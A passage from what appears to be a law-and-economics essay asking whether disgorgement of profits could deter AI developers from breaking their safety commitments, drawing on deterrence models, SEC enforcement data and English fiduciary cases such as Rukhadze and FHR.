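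Huang similarly concludes that defendants who are sure to be held liable, but don't know whether a court will order damages or disgorgement, make the same decision as if damages were certain. Suppose a start-up founder is deciding whether to infringe a patent. Disgorgement would leave her breaking even, so only the possibility of damages affects her choice. Huang regards this as useful because courts could sometimes order disgorgement when harm is hard to measure and still keep the incentives that damages create. It also means that ordering disgorgement more often doesn't necessarily increase deterrence.

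### Prices and prohibitions

The multiplied disgorgement award deters the lab from skipping the test even if skipping it would do only $40m of harm. By the economists' standard, deterring the lab in that case causes a loss of $260m, which is the lab's $300m gain minus the harm. The actual loss may be smaller, because some of the $300m could come from customers the lab took from rivals, who lose what the lab gains.

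Easterbrook and Fischel defend disgorgement on the grounds that it encourages people to negotiate. A trustee who would have to give up any secret profit has a reason to ask permission first and agree on a share. A lab that had promised one customer an eight-week test could likewise offer that customer a discount in exchange for permission to release the model early. If the lab made its promise to the public, it is much less clear whom it should ask.

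Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) gives a different reason for forbidding some profitable acts. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a short item in *Regulation*, summarises the argument. A price is what people pay for doing something permitted, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Cooter argues that officials should use prices if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions if they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm. Skipping a promised safety test seems to call for a sanction, since it is fairly easy to check whether a lab ran the test and very hard to put a value on the risk it created by not running it. This assumes that the promise set a sensible standard.

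Penalties normally jump as soon as a rule is broken. Even a slight violation brings the full penalty, so most people comply even if enforcement is patchy. In his later paper, Cooter argues that a large enough jump makes a multiplier unnecessary. Disgorgement often has no such jump. A lab that ended its eight-week test one week early might owe only the profit from that week, whereas a negligent lab could owe damages for all the harm its model caused.

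Cooter would reserve multiplied awards for deliberate wrongs. People make some mistakes however careful they are, and a penalty greater than the harm leads them to spend too much on avoiding mistakes. A lab that feared a $1.5bn award for a clerical error in its test records might check those records far more often than was worthwhile. Ordinary disgorgement carries less of this danger, because a lab that gained nothing from an honest mistake would have nothing to pay.

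### Errors in measuring the gain

*Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) makes the main economic case against gain-based liability. Even if every wrongdoer is caught, a court that slightly underestimates the gain fails to deter. If someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act and the court puts the gain at $950, the wrongdoer still comes out $50 ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A court that bases liability on harm can badly underestimate a $200,000 loss and still order far more than $1,000.

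They illustrate the difference with a million people who each have the chance to commit a harmful act. The gains vary evenly from $1 to $100, and so do the harms. A court errs by up to $1 in measuring each, and people can predict its errors. Social welfare (the gains minus the harms from the acts that go ahead) is 32% below the ideal if liability depends on gain, but less than 1% below if it depends on harm. Even when errors about harm reach $25 and errors about gain stay within $1, the losses are 35% with gain-based liability and 4% with harm-based.

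This result depends on people knowing in advance which way the court will err. If they don't, and the errors average out to zero, a wrongdoer who is certain to pay expects to pay the true gain. But a lab has reason to expect an underestimate, because it holds most of the records and the claimant usually has to persuade the court that the breach caused the profit. Nebraska lost *Kansas v. Nebraska*, but the U.S. Supreme Court's award left it with a good part of its gain.

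Polinsky and Shavell's preference for harm-based liability also depends on courts being able to measure harm reasonably well. They acknowledge that gain is sometimes easier to measure, as with the money a factory saves by not installing pollution controls, but still prefer a rough estimate of the harm. Their advice makes sense for an oil spill or a factory's emissions. It is less useful when a lab skips a test and no accident follows, because the court has no loss to estimate. Damages for accidents would still discourage the breach, but only if the lab expected to pay them when an accident happened.

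The timing of a disgorgement claim matters for the same reason. Polinsky and Shavell consider an act that earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. If the wrongdoer gives up its gain only when the harm occurs, its expected payment is $50, which is too little to deter it because the act earns $100. Harm-based liability would deter it by raising the expected payment to $250.

Suppose skipping the test creates a 10% chance of an accident that does $5bn of harm, and that someone will certainly sue if it happens. If claimants sue only after an accident, the lab expects to pay $30m if they seek disgorgement and $500m if they seek damages. To deter the lab, disgorgement therefore needs someone who is willing and able to sue over the breach itself, before any harm occurs.

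Polinsky and Shavell suggest a compromise in which the court adds a margin to the gain, so that a slight underestimate will not make the act profitable. The total could still be well below the harm, which would keep down the cost of litigation. The margin would not help much if the probability of enforcement were low. If that probability were 20%, the margin for the invented lab would have to be four times its gain.

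### Labs that cannot pay

The $500m figure assumes that the lab could pay $5bn. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that those who can't pay a liability in full consider only what they can lose. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100m in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, since an accident would cost it at most $100m.

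If the hypothetical lab has only $1bn, it can pay at most that much in damages, so a 10% chance of a $5bn accident costs it $100m on average. That is less than its $300m gain, so damages no longer deter the breach. An accident would also leave most of the victims' losses uncompensated.

The gap can be much wider for catastrophic risks. Cooter proposes a way to set damages for harms that money cannot make good, such as the death of a child. The court divides the cost of the expected precaution by the reduction in risk it brings. If society expects a company to spend $100 to reduce the chance of a death by one in 10,000, the damages for a death are $1m. The method is close to multiplied disgorgement because it starts from what the company saved by skipping the precaution. If the invented lab's test costs $300m and reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one in 1,000, the damages for a catastrophe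 are $300bn, which even a developer with Anthropic's revenue could not readily pay.

The same limit applies to the multiplier. If a court multiplies the $300m gain by five, a lab with $1bn will treat the $1.5bn award as $1bn, which at a 20% chance of enforcement is an expected cost of $200m. No financial penalty can deter that lab unless the chance of enforcement is above 30%, which is its gain divided by its assets. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have wrongly treated escaping detection and being unable to pay as one problem. Larger awards can make up for weak detection, but they add no deterrence once they exceed what the defendant can pay.

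Making liability depend on a breach can help. Shavell finds that people with limited assets take more care under a negligence rule, where they pay only if they were careless, than under strict liability. Suppose the lab has $4bn and that running the test reduces the chance of the $5bn accident from 10% to 3%. Under strict liability the lab pays for any accident, so the test saves it 7% of $4bn, or $280m, which isn't worth giving up $300m. If the lab pays only when it broke its promise, the test saves it 10% of $4bn, or $400m, so it runs the test. The court would have to award the full loss, without a reduction for accidents the test might have missed.

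Shavell also discusses compulsory insurance, which makes an injurer pay in advance for harm it could not afford afterwards. If insurance were voluntary, someone with $30,000 in assets would have little reason to buy $100,000 of cover, since seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses they would never bear. Insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the insured is. If insurers cannot observe this at all, compulsory insurance may leave the insured with no financial reason to be careful. An insurer could fairly easily confirm that an AI lab ran a promised test, but would have more trouble judging whether the test was any good.

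The other solutions have their own drawbacks. Regulators could require AI labs to hold a minimum level of assets, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that such rules may exclude poorer companies that ought to take part. Courts could make a parent company or shareholders pay, which gives those with any control over the lab a reason to supervise it. A regulator can require the precaution directly if it knows what to require. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money left to lose, but they are costly to impose.

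### What disgorgement does well

Disgorgement avoids some of these difficulties because it takes money that the wrongdoer has recently made. A lab with $1bn can pay back a $300m gain, but it couldn't pay for a $5bn accident. The money may be gone, though, by the time the lab has to repay it. Disgorgement also works when nobody can measure the harm.

A disgorgement order may take more than the true gain. Cooter and Freedman thought that the remedy often includes disguised punishment. In the invented case, a court might refuse to let the lab deduct the $120m it spent serving customers, and order it to pay $420m. With a 20% chance of enforcement, the lab would still expect a net gain of $216m.

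A lab that is caught also has to pay lawyers, its executives lose time, and customers or staff may leave. Call these additional losses K. They deter the breach if pK is greater than (1 − p)G, so K must be larger when enforcement is less likely. The table shows the K required for a gain of $300m.

| Enforcement probability | Expected payoff with disgorgement alone | Additional losses needed to deter |
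|---|---|---|
| 10% | $270m | $2.7bn |
| 20% | $240m | $1.2bn |
| 50% | $150m | $300m |
| 90% | $30m | About $33m |
| 100% | $0 | Any amount |

Ordinary disgorgement can therefore be enough if enforcement is very likely. If p is 90%, the costs of a long lawsuit and a few lost contracts could make up the missing $33m. Disgorgement is most likely to be enough for promises that outsiders can check, such as Anthropic's schedule for publishing Risk Reports. But p also includes the chance of winning in court and collecting the money. Everyone could see that xAI's coding model had failed the company's own honesty threshold, but that doesn't mean anyone could have sued.

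If the invented lab has only a 20% chance of having to pay, adding legal costs to the award is unlikely to deter it. Polinsky and Shavell cite research from the 1980s that found nearly a dollar of legal and related costs for every dollar that defendants paid in American injury cases other than car accidents. If the lab bore $300m in such costs on top of a $300m award, its expected payoff would fall from $240m to $180m.

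Loss of reputation could matter more, but it's much harder to estimate. A customer who learns that a lab skipped a safety test may leave whether or not anyone sues. Disgorgement removes the profit that would otherwise outweigh that loss, so the loss can be enough to deter the lab.

A lab that keeps $300m for five years and then returns only that sum has had an interest-free loan. Charging interest mainly cancels that benefit, and it adds to deterrence only if the court's rate is higher than the return the lab earned on the money.

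### Gambles that fail

So far the lab has known that it would gain $300m, but an early release might lose money. Suppose it has an even chance of gaining $700m or losing $100m, which still averages $300m. Disgorgement takes back any gain but does not refund a loss. At 20% enforcement, the expected payoff is $230m, slightly less than when the gain was certain. If enforcement is certain, the lab expects to lose $50m, so disgorgement alone deters the breach. In this example, it does so whenever the probability of enforcement is above about 86%.

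Disgorgement helps when the lab bears the cost of failure itself, but it does not address the risk to other people. If two labs skipped the same test and released equally dangerous models, but only one attracted customers, only that lab would have any profit to give up.

The problem is worst when a model causes a serious accident and the lab has to withdraw it. Refunds and lost sales may cancel out everything the early release earned, leaving no net profit to disgorge. The victims would have to claim damages from whatever assets the lab had left.

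## Evidence from securities enforcement

In theory, disgorgement alone should rarely deter a wrongdoer who has a fair chance of getting away with it. American securities law is the best place to check, because the SEC has been taking profits from wrongdoers for more than fifty years and publishes its results. But the SEC seldom uses disgorgement alone. An insider trader who has to give up his gains usually pays a fine as well, may lose the right to work in finance and sometimes goes to prison. If insider trading falls after a crackdown, any of these could be the reason.

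### From Texas Gulf Sulphur to *Kokesh*

The securities laws of the 1930s gave the SEC no power to obtain money. It could seek injunctions, revoke registrations and ban people from the industry. *Public Enforcement After Kokesh* (Velikonja, 2019) explains that the agency began asking courts for money in the 1960s, in addition to injunctions. In 1965 it sued Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, along with insiders who had bought shares before the company announced a large ore discovery. A federal appeals court confirmed in 1971 that the SEC could make such insiders give up their trading profits.

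In 1990, Congress expressly authorised disgorgement in the SEC's administrative hearings. No statute did the same for court cases, where judges relied on their general equitable powers, though Congress passed several laws that assumed courts could order it.

Charles Kokesh's case unsettled this arrangement. Kokesh controlled two investment advisory firms, and between 1995 and 2007 he took about $45m from funds with more than 21,000 investors. He targeted people with $5,000 or less to invest because they were less likely to sue. The SEC sued him in 2009, and the trial court eventually ordered him to pay nearly $35m in disgorgement, more than $18m in interest and a fine of about $2.4m. The fine was small because federal law gives the government five years to seek a penalty, and the U.S. Supreme Court had decided in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the five years run from the violation, even if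 nobody has discovered it.

In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that disgorgement is a penalty and therefore subject to the five-year limit on penalty claims. It reasoned that the SEC seeks disgorgement to redress public wrongs and deter violations, and that the money does not always go to victims. The limit reduced Kokesh's disgorgement to $5m. Velikonja objects that any government sanction deters somebody, so the Court's reasoning about deterrence would make every sanction a penalty.

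The SEC estimated that *Kokesh* cost it $1.1bn in disgorgement over the next two years. Velikonja thinks this figure is almost certainly too high, because the agency often waives payment when a defendant is bankrupt or cooperates. A footnote in *Kokesh* also raised doubts about whether courts could order disgorgement for the SEC at all, which led to *Liu*. In January 2021, Congress extended the time limit from five years to ten for violations that require intent or recklessness, and left it at five for the rest.

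A five-year time limit makes enforcement less likely, but perhaps not by much for someone deciding whether to start a fraud. Velikonja argues that offenders cannot count on staying hidden that long. The limit matters more to an offender who has already stayed hidden for five years, because with each further year of fraud, another year of old profits can no longer be recovered. The same would be true of an AI developer that had secretly skipped the same safety test for every new model for more than five years.

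### Who gives up profits

Velikonja examined the SEC's independent enforcement actions from fiscal years 2010 to 2018, which covered 8,197 defendants. In the cases it won, the agency obtained some disgorgement from 56% of defendants.

The SEC obtained orders for $144.9bn in disgorgement over the nine years, but $128bn of that came from two orders against former employees of Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud. The SEC treated both orders as satisfied by the sums those employees owed in their criminal cases. In cases where no payment elsewhere counted towards its order, the SEC secured $22.8bn, 61% of it disgorgement.

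| Defendants | Disgorgement | Civil fines |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and private firms | $8.0bn | $3.0bn |
| Public companies and their subsidiaries | $5.8bn | $6.0bn |
| Total | $13.8bn | $9.0bn |

Most of the private firms were shell companies that individual defendants controlled. Public companies and their subsidiaries made up less than 10% of defendants but accounted for two-thirds of the fines.

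When a defendant had to give up profits, disgorgement typically made up 78% of the total owed, which makes the total about 1.28 times the gain. Considering money alone, a penalty of that size makes a violation unprofitable only if the chance of having to pay is above 78%. The SEC's other sanctions may also deter a good deal, and Velikonja calls professional bans and the loss of registration the most fearsome of them.

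Penalties for insider trading are somewhat heavier. *Disgorgement in Insider Trading Cases* (Winship, 2018) examines cases that the SEC resolved between 2005 and 2015. By law, the fine can be up to three times the profit made or loss avoided. But *Disgorgement After Kokesh*, Winship's summary of the research, reports that more than half of the defendants paid "one plus one", meaning disgorgement plus a fine of the same size. An insider who expects that outcome loses money on average if the chance of enforcement is above 50%. Even disgorgement plus the maximum fine totals only four times the profit, which is less than the five times needed to deter the hypothetical lab.

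The SEC obtains disgorgement in almost 90% of insider trading cases but only 28% of accounting fraud cases. An insider's profit is easy to see in his brokerage account. A company that inflates its earnings may receive no identifiable sum as a result, although Velikonja notes that it can benefit by selling overpriced shares, using them to buy other companies or borrowing more cheaply. An AI developer that attracts investors by releasing a model early gains in a similarly indirect way, and the SEC's record suggests that this part of its gain would be hard to recover.

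Companies give up large profits in foreign bribery cases, where the SEC can identify a bribe, the contract it won and what the contract earned. The SEC has sought disgorgement in these cases even when no investor was obviously harmed. The revenue from eight weeks of early sales may be closer to these profits than to the benefits of false accounts.

Authorities also find insider trading unusually quickly. Stock exchanges and regulators monitor trading constantly, and a burst of buying before a takeover bid is conspicuous. Only about 12% of insider trading cases included violations more than five years old, compared with 37% of all SEC cases. Investment advisers like Kokesh are harder to watch. The SEC examined about 17% of registered advisers in 2018, and some fraudsters never register. A skipped safety test is more like an adviser's theft than an insider's trade, because the main evidence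 is in the developer's own files.

### Orders and payments

The SEC's latest figures should be read with the same care as the older ones. For fiscal year 2025, the SEC (2026) announced orders worth $17.9bn, including $10.8bn in disgorgement and interest. The total falls to $2.7bn in *SEC Win on Core Enforcement Tool Would Still Leave Payback Gaps* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), which excludes amounts satisfied in other proceedings and the judgments in a long-running case over R. Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. For fiscal year 2026, the SEC (2026) reported $1.095bn in orders, with $235m of the disgorgement satisfied in a separate case.

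| Fiscal year | Disgorgement and interest ordered | After those exclusions | Civil penalties ordered | Returned to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.8bn | $1.4bn | $7.2bn ($1.3bn after exclusions) | $262m |
| 2026 | $752m | $517m | $343m | $731m |

The money investors receive in a year often comes from older cases, so the last column is not a share of the others. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Sripetch*, Justice Gorsuch complained that a "reasonably good collection agent" would get more of the money back to victims. Part of the problem is that finding the victims and calculating what each one lost can take years. For deterrence, though, who ends up with the money doesn't matter, as long as the wrongdoer has paid it.

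Wrongdoers often don't pay the SEC in full. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported in *SEC Only Collects Half Of Fraud-Related Fines* that the agency had collected 55% of the $20bn it imposed over five fiscal years ending in 2018, and 60% of the $14.6bn from the five years before. In 2018 alone the rate was 28%, partly because the SEC let the Brazilian oil company Petrobras pay $1.7bn to the Brazilian authorities instead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had collected only 14% of the $3.1bn in disgorgement ordered from 1995 to 2001. But GAO warned that a few very large orders made the rate swing widely from year to year, and that it was a poor guide to how well the programme worked.

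GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) put the SEC's collections for fiscal year 2025 at $4.8bn but did not show how much of that was disgorgement. The total is more than the $2.7bn left after Bloomberg Government's exclusions, so much of it presumably came from earlier orders.

Collection rates this low would badly weaken a deterrent. If a court is certain to order disgorgement but the SEC can expect to collect only 55% of it, the wrongdoer keeps 45% of the gain on average. An established AI developer would probably pay much more than 55%. Fraudsters have already spent much of the money that the SEC fails to collect, and a company that wants to stay in business cannot easily ignore a court order.

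### How insiders respond to enforcement

Researchers can't observe most illegal trading directly, so they look for traces of it in share prices. If a company's shares rise in the days before it announces good results, some buyers may have known the results in advance. *Do SEC Detections Deter Insider Trading* uses these run-ups to test what happens after the SEC publicly exposes an insider trading case, with a sample of 398 cases. It uses difference-in-differences to compare the change in run-ups at the firms involved with the changes at other firms in the same industry and at firms in unrelated industries.

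After an insider was exposed, price run-ups among firms close to the case fell by 0.7%, which presumably means about 70 cents on a $100 share. The researchers suggest that people with inside information raised their estimate of the chance of getting caught. This is plausible, but the SEC is more likely to notice a firm when its run-ups are unusually large, and those would tend to shrink anyway. The comparison with other firms only partly corrects for this. An exposed insider also faces a fine, dismissal and embarrassing publicity as well as disgorgement, so the study is evidence about the probability of enforcement rather than about any particular sanction.

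Ghoshal, Bengtzen and Roberts studied a related offence in *Short memories* (2020). Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the SEC proposed in 1999, forbids companies from giving important information to favoured investors before telling the public. The researchers used correlations in market data to estimate how much informed trading came before each quarterly earnings announcement by S&P 500 companies from 1995 to 2015. Leakage fell immediately after SEC enforcement actions, and fell further when the action followed a long period without enforcement.

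The researchers also looked at three occasions when the SEC escalated, which they describe in a summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How SEC Enforcement Affects Insider Leakage*. The SEC proposed the rule, fined an individual insider for the first time in 2003, and in 2010 first made an insider pay from his own pocket instead of the company's. Each step brought a particularly sharp drop in leakage, and the researchers estimate that the effect lasted about 24 months.

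That estimate rests on only three escalations, and they happened around the same time as other events, including Congress tightening corporate law in 2002 after the Enron scandal and prosecutors charging the head of the Galleon hedge fund with insider trading in 2009. None of the three escalations involved disgorgement. The SEC presumably used fines because an insider who tips off an analyst may make no profit that a court could take.

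If the 24-month estimate is roughly right, one large award against an AI developer might make its competitors more careful for only a couple of years, after which the regulator would have to bring another case. The SEC's own deterrent effect may also be weakening, since it filed 235 standalone actions in fiscal year 2026, down from 303 in 2025. The SEC says it is concentrating on serious fraud, but insiders who judge their risk by the number of cases may conclude that the risk has fallen.

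*Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, by Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, comes closer to testing the effect of the sanction's size. It uses records from 530 SEC investigations, which show when insiders received a tip and how they traded on it. It also uses two events that changed the penalties insiders could expect. When the legal risk was higher, insiders traded less aggressively, traded earlier and concentrated on more valuable tips. The authors explain this with a model in which penalties are proportional to profits, as disgorgement is. But the penalties insiders faced also included fines and possible prison, so the study does not show the effect of disgorgement alone.

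A sanction that only takes back the gain might still reduce the size of a violation when larger violations are easier to detect. Suppose the invented lab could cut its eight-week test to four weeks, gaining $150m with a 15% chance of enforcement, or skip it, gaining $300m with a 60% chance. With no sanction, it would skip the test. Under disgorgement, it would keep an average of $120m by skipping the test and $127.5m by halving it, so it would run half the test. It would still break its promise, and whether half a test is much safer than none depends on the test.

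*The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), by Bhattacharya and Daouk, reports that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Investors should demand a lower return for holding shares if they worry less about trading against insiders. This return, called the cost of equity, did not change when a country passed a law, but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

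A government that begins prosecuting insiders may also be improving its financial regulation in other ways, though the researchers controlled for several other factors. Their measure also captures investors' beliefs, which may differ from insiders' behavior. The study cannot separate the effect of disgorgement from that of prison or fines, and it gives little evidence about how large a sanction needs to be. It suggests that a rule allowing disgorgement for broken safety commitments might achieve very little until somebody used it.

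### The share-price reaction to *Kokesh*

*Kokesh* offers a better chance to isolate disgorgement, because the decision weakened that remedy and left most others unchanged. Fines were already subject to the five-year limit, and criminal penalties did not change. Brown, Gale and Huffman (2018) ran an event study, which measures how share prices move around the dates when investors learn something new, of *Kokesh v. SEC* and a second decision, *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), which concerned the appointment of the SEC's in-house judges. Share prices fell significantly in response to both rulings. They fell more at firms where theft by insiders was a greater risk and at firms closer to an SEC office, where enforcement tends to be more effective.

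Brown, in *Kokesh v. SEC*, also describes a version that leaves out *Lucia*. That version again found a significant fall for the average firm, with a stronger effect at firms with good governance and a weaker one at firms for which enforcement was expensive. Velikonja reports that a 2019 draft examined six dates around the decision, and describes the effect as small.

The authors conclude that shareholders value SEC enforcement and thought the *Kokesh* ruling made their companies less valuable, even though it limited what the SEC could take from those companies. But the study measures investors' expectations and does not show that fraud increased after the ruling. Investors may also have been worried about recovering stolen money, which has nothing to do with deterrence.

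The dates are also a problem. The authors treat the decision as unanticipated, but Velikonja writes that it surprised few people after a bruising hearing. If investors had already guessed the result, prices would have moved before the ruling. Using several dates helps, but the legal change affected every American company at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Any other news on those days could have moved the whole market.

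*Kokesh* also mainly benefited individuals who ran long frauds and then fought the case, rather than the firms in the study. Public companies were about 6% of the defendants in Velikonja's data and accounted for 3.5% of disgorgement, including the amounts satisfied elsewhere. Many of them sign agreements that pause the limitations period while the SEC investigates, hoping to persuade it not to sue.

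### Section 16(b)

Section 16(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 takes short-term trading profits from a company's directors, senior officers and large shareholders without adding a fine. If one of them buys and sells the company's shares within six months, any profit belongs to the company. A director who buys at $10 and sells four months later at $15 owes the company $5 a share, even if she had no inside information. If the company fails to claim the money, a shareholder can sue on its behalf.

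The rule is easy to enforce. Insiders have to report their trades publicly, so anyone can look for a purchase and a sale less than six months apart, and nobody has to prove intent, use of secret information, or harm. Enforcement is therefore unusually likely, which is when disgorgement should work best.

Agrawal and Jaffe tested the rule in *Does Section 16b Deter Insider Trading by Target Managers?* (1995) by studying managers of companies that were about to merge into another company. Such managers often know about the deal in advance and could profit by buying shares before the announcement, but they may have to give up the profit if the deal closes within six months of the purchase. Agrawal and Jaffe found that managers bought fewer shares before merger announcements, as one would expect if the rule deterred them.

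This is the closest thing to direct evidence that the prospect of losing only the profit changes behaviour. The test is imperfect because managers may hold back for fear of a fraud case or the embarrassment of a suspicious trade in the public record. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare trades that section 16(b) covers with equally suspicious trades just outside the six months.

Section 16(b) can also take more than the true profit, because courts match the lowest purchase price with the highest sale price. Suppose a director buys 100 shares at $20 and sells them at $15, then buys another 100 at $10 and sells them at $12, all within six months. She has lost $300. A court would pair the $10 purchase with the $15 sale, ignore the $20 purchase and the $12 sale, and order her to pay the company $500. An insider who knows about this method has more reason to avoid short-term trading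 than he would under ordinary disgorgement.

Section 16(b) is also easy to get around. A manager who hears about a takeover can cancel a planned sale and wait for the price to rise. He profits from the secret without making any trade, so the rule does not apply. An AI developer could avoid disgorgement in much the same way, by amending a safety commitment before acting against it.

Section 16(b) is a useful model for safety commitments that outsiders can check, such as Anthropic's reporting schedule. But Congress had to decide in advance who could claim an insider's profits, and nobody has decided who could claim a developer's profits from breaking a safety commitment.

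### Larger sanctions, and who responds to them

Velikonja is sceptical that *Kokesh* led to much more fraud, because there is little evidence that larger sanctions reduce misconduct. Research on ordinary crime has found that mandatory minimum sentences, "three strikes" laws and the death penalty do not affect crime rates. Higher penalties have reduced tax evasion, speeding and illegal parking, but in cases where the authorities also made enforcement more frequent and visible.

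In Velikonja's view, most people obey the law because of self-respect, social norms and the rules of the organisations they belong to. Those who commit securities fraud tend to be overconfident and may know little about the penalties except that some white-collar criminals go to jail. Many offend again. Velikonja cites one study in which 27% of the financial advisers who committed misconduct were repeat offenders. Repeat offending shows that punishment often fails to change the people who experience it, but it is a weak argument against deterrence in general, because people whom the law deterred never appear in the data.

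Public companies may be different. They have lawyers and compliance departments, and Velikonja describes compliance as a cost that a company weighs against its benefits. If the possible sanctions fall, the company may spend less on compliance. Public companies and their subsidiaries also settled during the SEC's investigation in about 80% of cases, compared with 41% for individuals, which suggests that they are at least more willing to weigh what it would cost to fight the SEC. Velikonja predicts lower compliance spending but did not measure how companies behaved after *Kokesh*.

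A large AI developer is much more like a public company than like Charles Kokesh. It has lawyers to advise it, and it expects to still exist when a court rules. If Velikonja is right, it would respond to the threat of disgorgement more than the SEC's usual defendants do. But a company that calculates carefully will also recognize when the expected gain from a breach exceeds the expected penalty.

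## Evidence from fiduciary duties and executive pay

The SEC usually combines disgorgement with fines and bans, so its separate effect is hard to see. Courts have long used disgorgement without fines or bans against fiduciaries, people such as trustees, company directors and agents who have undertaken to act for someone else in a relationship of trust. A fiduciary who makes an unauthorised profit from that position must hand it over to the principal, the person or company they act for. Judges often say this rule deters disloyalty, but there is much less research on whether it does.

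### Honest fiduciaries who had to pay

Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor found no fraud but still made him give up the lease and the profits, while admitting it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, quotes a modern judge's explanation that a trustee who could take the lease after a refusal might not try very hard to get it renewed for the child.

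Two later decisions of the House of Lords applied the rule to people who had benefited their principals. In *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942), a cinema company wanted to lease two more cinemas through a subsidiary but could not afford all of the subsidiary's shares. Its directors bought some of them and soon sold them at a profit. They had to pay that profit to the company, although they had acted honestly and the company could not have bought the shares itself.

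*Boardman v Phipps*, decided a quarter of a century later, concerned a family trust that owned shares in a badly run company. The trust's solicitor and one member of the family bought most of the other shares with their own money, using information they had obtained while acting for the trust. They turned the company round, and the trust's shares rose in value too. The House of Lords still made them give up their profit, though it let them keep an equitable allowance, a payment for their work and skill.

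Wilde explains that, after *Boardman*, a fiduciary must give up the profit unless the principal gave fully informed consent. This applies even if the fiduciary acted in good faith, caused no loss, made money for the principal or earned the profit with its own work and capital.

Some scholars think disgorgement deters the wrong people. John Langbein complained in 2005 that the House of Lords was telling trustees not to create value for their beneficiaries if the trustees might also benefit. A trustee can avoid the problem by getting the beneficiaries' consent, but this may be difficult when there are many of them.

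### *Rukhadze* and profits that would have come anyway

In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), three businessmen asked the UK Supreme Court to soften the rule. Irakli Rukhadze and two colleagues had held senior positions with firms that were recovering a late Georgian billionaire's assets for his family. They fell out with the firms, disparaged them to the family, resigned and took over the work. Their net profit was about $179m. The trial judge let them keep 25% as an equitable allowance and ordered them to pay the remaining $134m.

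The defendants wanted the court to adopt a "but for" test, under which a fiduciary gives up only the profit it would not have made without the breach. They argued that they owed nothing because they could have resigned earlier and won the same work lawfully. Alternatively, they said they owed only half, because the trial judge had found that, without a breach, they would probably have agreed to split the profits equally with the firms.

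All seven judges rejected both arguments. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, held that the profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes it, so there is no reason to ask what would have happened otherwise. He said the rule's essential purpose was to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that the main disincentive, apart from loyalty itself, was the "inevitability" of having to account for the profit. Fiduciaries would have less reason to ask for consent first if they could argue later that the principal would have given it.

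The other three agreed with the result but not with all of Lord Briggs's reasoning. Lord Burrows thought there were good reasons of principle and policy to ignore profits that the defendants might have made lawfully. Lady Rose noted that Parliament had put the directors' rules into the Companies Act 2006 and thought Parliament should decide on any major change.

Lord Leggatt accepted a but-for test and found that the defendants failed it. In his view, the court should imagine their conduct changed only as much as necessary to remove the breach. They would then have resigned and left the opportunity alone, earning nothing from it. He also denied that equity should deter people by punishing them, arguing that this aim could also justify making a fiduciary pay three times the profit.

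The figures in the case show how much the argument about half the profit matters for deterrence. Suppose the defendants' lawful alternative was an equal split worth about $90m, and they cared only about their average payoff. The table shows how likely enforcement would have to be to make breaking the rule the worse choice.

| What the court takes | Payment if caught | Enforcement probability needed to deter |
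|---|---|---|
| Half the profit, as the defendants proposed | About $90m | None is enough, since they break even at 100% |
| All the profit, less a 25% allowance | $134m | Above about 67% |
| All the profit, with no allowance | About $179m | Above 50% |

If a court took only half, the defendants would end up with the same amount as from an honest deal, even if enforcement were certain. The actual order left them with about $45m, half that amount. The fiduciary rule can therefore deter more than a pure disgorgement order, because it also takes profit that the fiduciary could have made without the breach.

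Wilde argues that the defendants had a good case for paying only half, which would still have cost them some $90m. In his view, deterrence in this area traditionally means taking the unauthorised gain without also denying people the pay they would have agreed for their work. Paying half may be fairer to the defendants, but it would bring back the weakness of ordinary disgorgement.

Lord Briggs thought the rule deterred more because nobody could be sure of getting an allowance. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, finds this unconvincing. On the simple theory of deterrence, uncertainty about the allowance deters only people who dislike risk, while everyone else responds to its average size. Lord Burrows would ordinarily refuse any allowance for a deliberate or cynical breach. With these figures, refusing it would reduce the probability of enforcement needed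 to deter a breach from 67% to 50%.

### Secret commissions

English law also gives the principal ownership of a bribe. The UK Supreme Court's *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014) concerned investors who had bought the company that owned the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel for €211.5m. Cedar, the consultancy that negotiated the purchase for them, had also agreed to take a €10m fee from the seller if the sale went through, and did not properly disclose this to them. The trial judge ordered Cedar to pay the investors €10m but refused to declare that the money was theirs. The Court of Appeal held that Cedar had received the fee on constructive trust for the investors, and the Supreme Court agreed.

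The judges admitted that earlier cases did not clearly settle the question. They preferred a trust because it made the rule simpler and because bribes undermine confidence in business. They gave little weight to the concern that a trust puts the principal ahead of the agent's unsecured creditors, because the bribe should never have been among the agent's assets and often leaves the principal with a worse deal.

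A trust over a bribe deters an agent more than a debt does if the agent expects to invest the bribe well, because the agent must also give up any growth in the asset. The trust's priority over other creditors probably adds much less deterrence, because an insolvent agent loses its assets whoever receives them.

The court ordered George Blake, who had only broken a contract, to pay money but did not impose a trust on his profits. An AI developer in England would therefore have more to lose if its safety commitment created a fiduciary duty than if it created only a contractual one.

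### When American states let companies waive the rule

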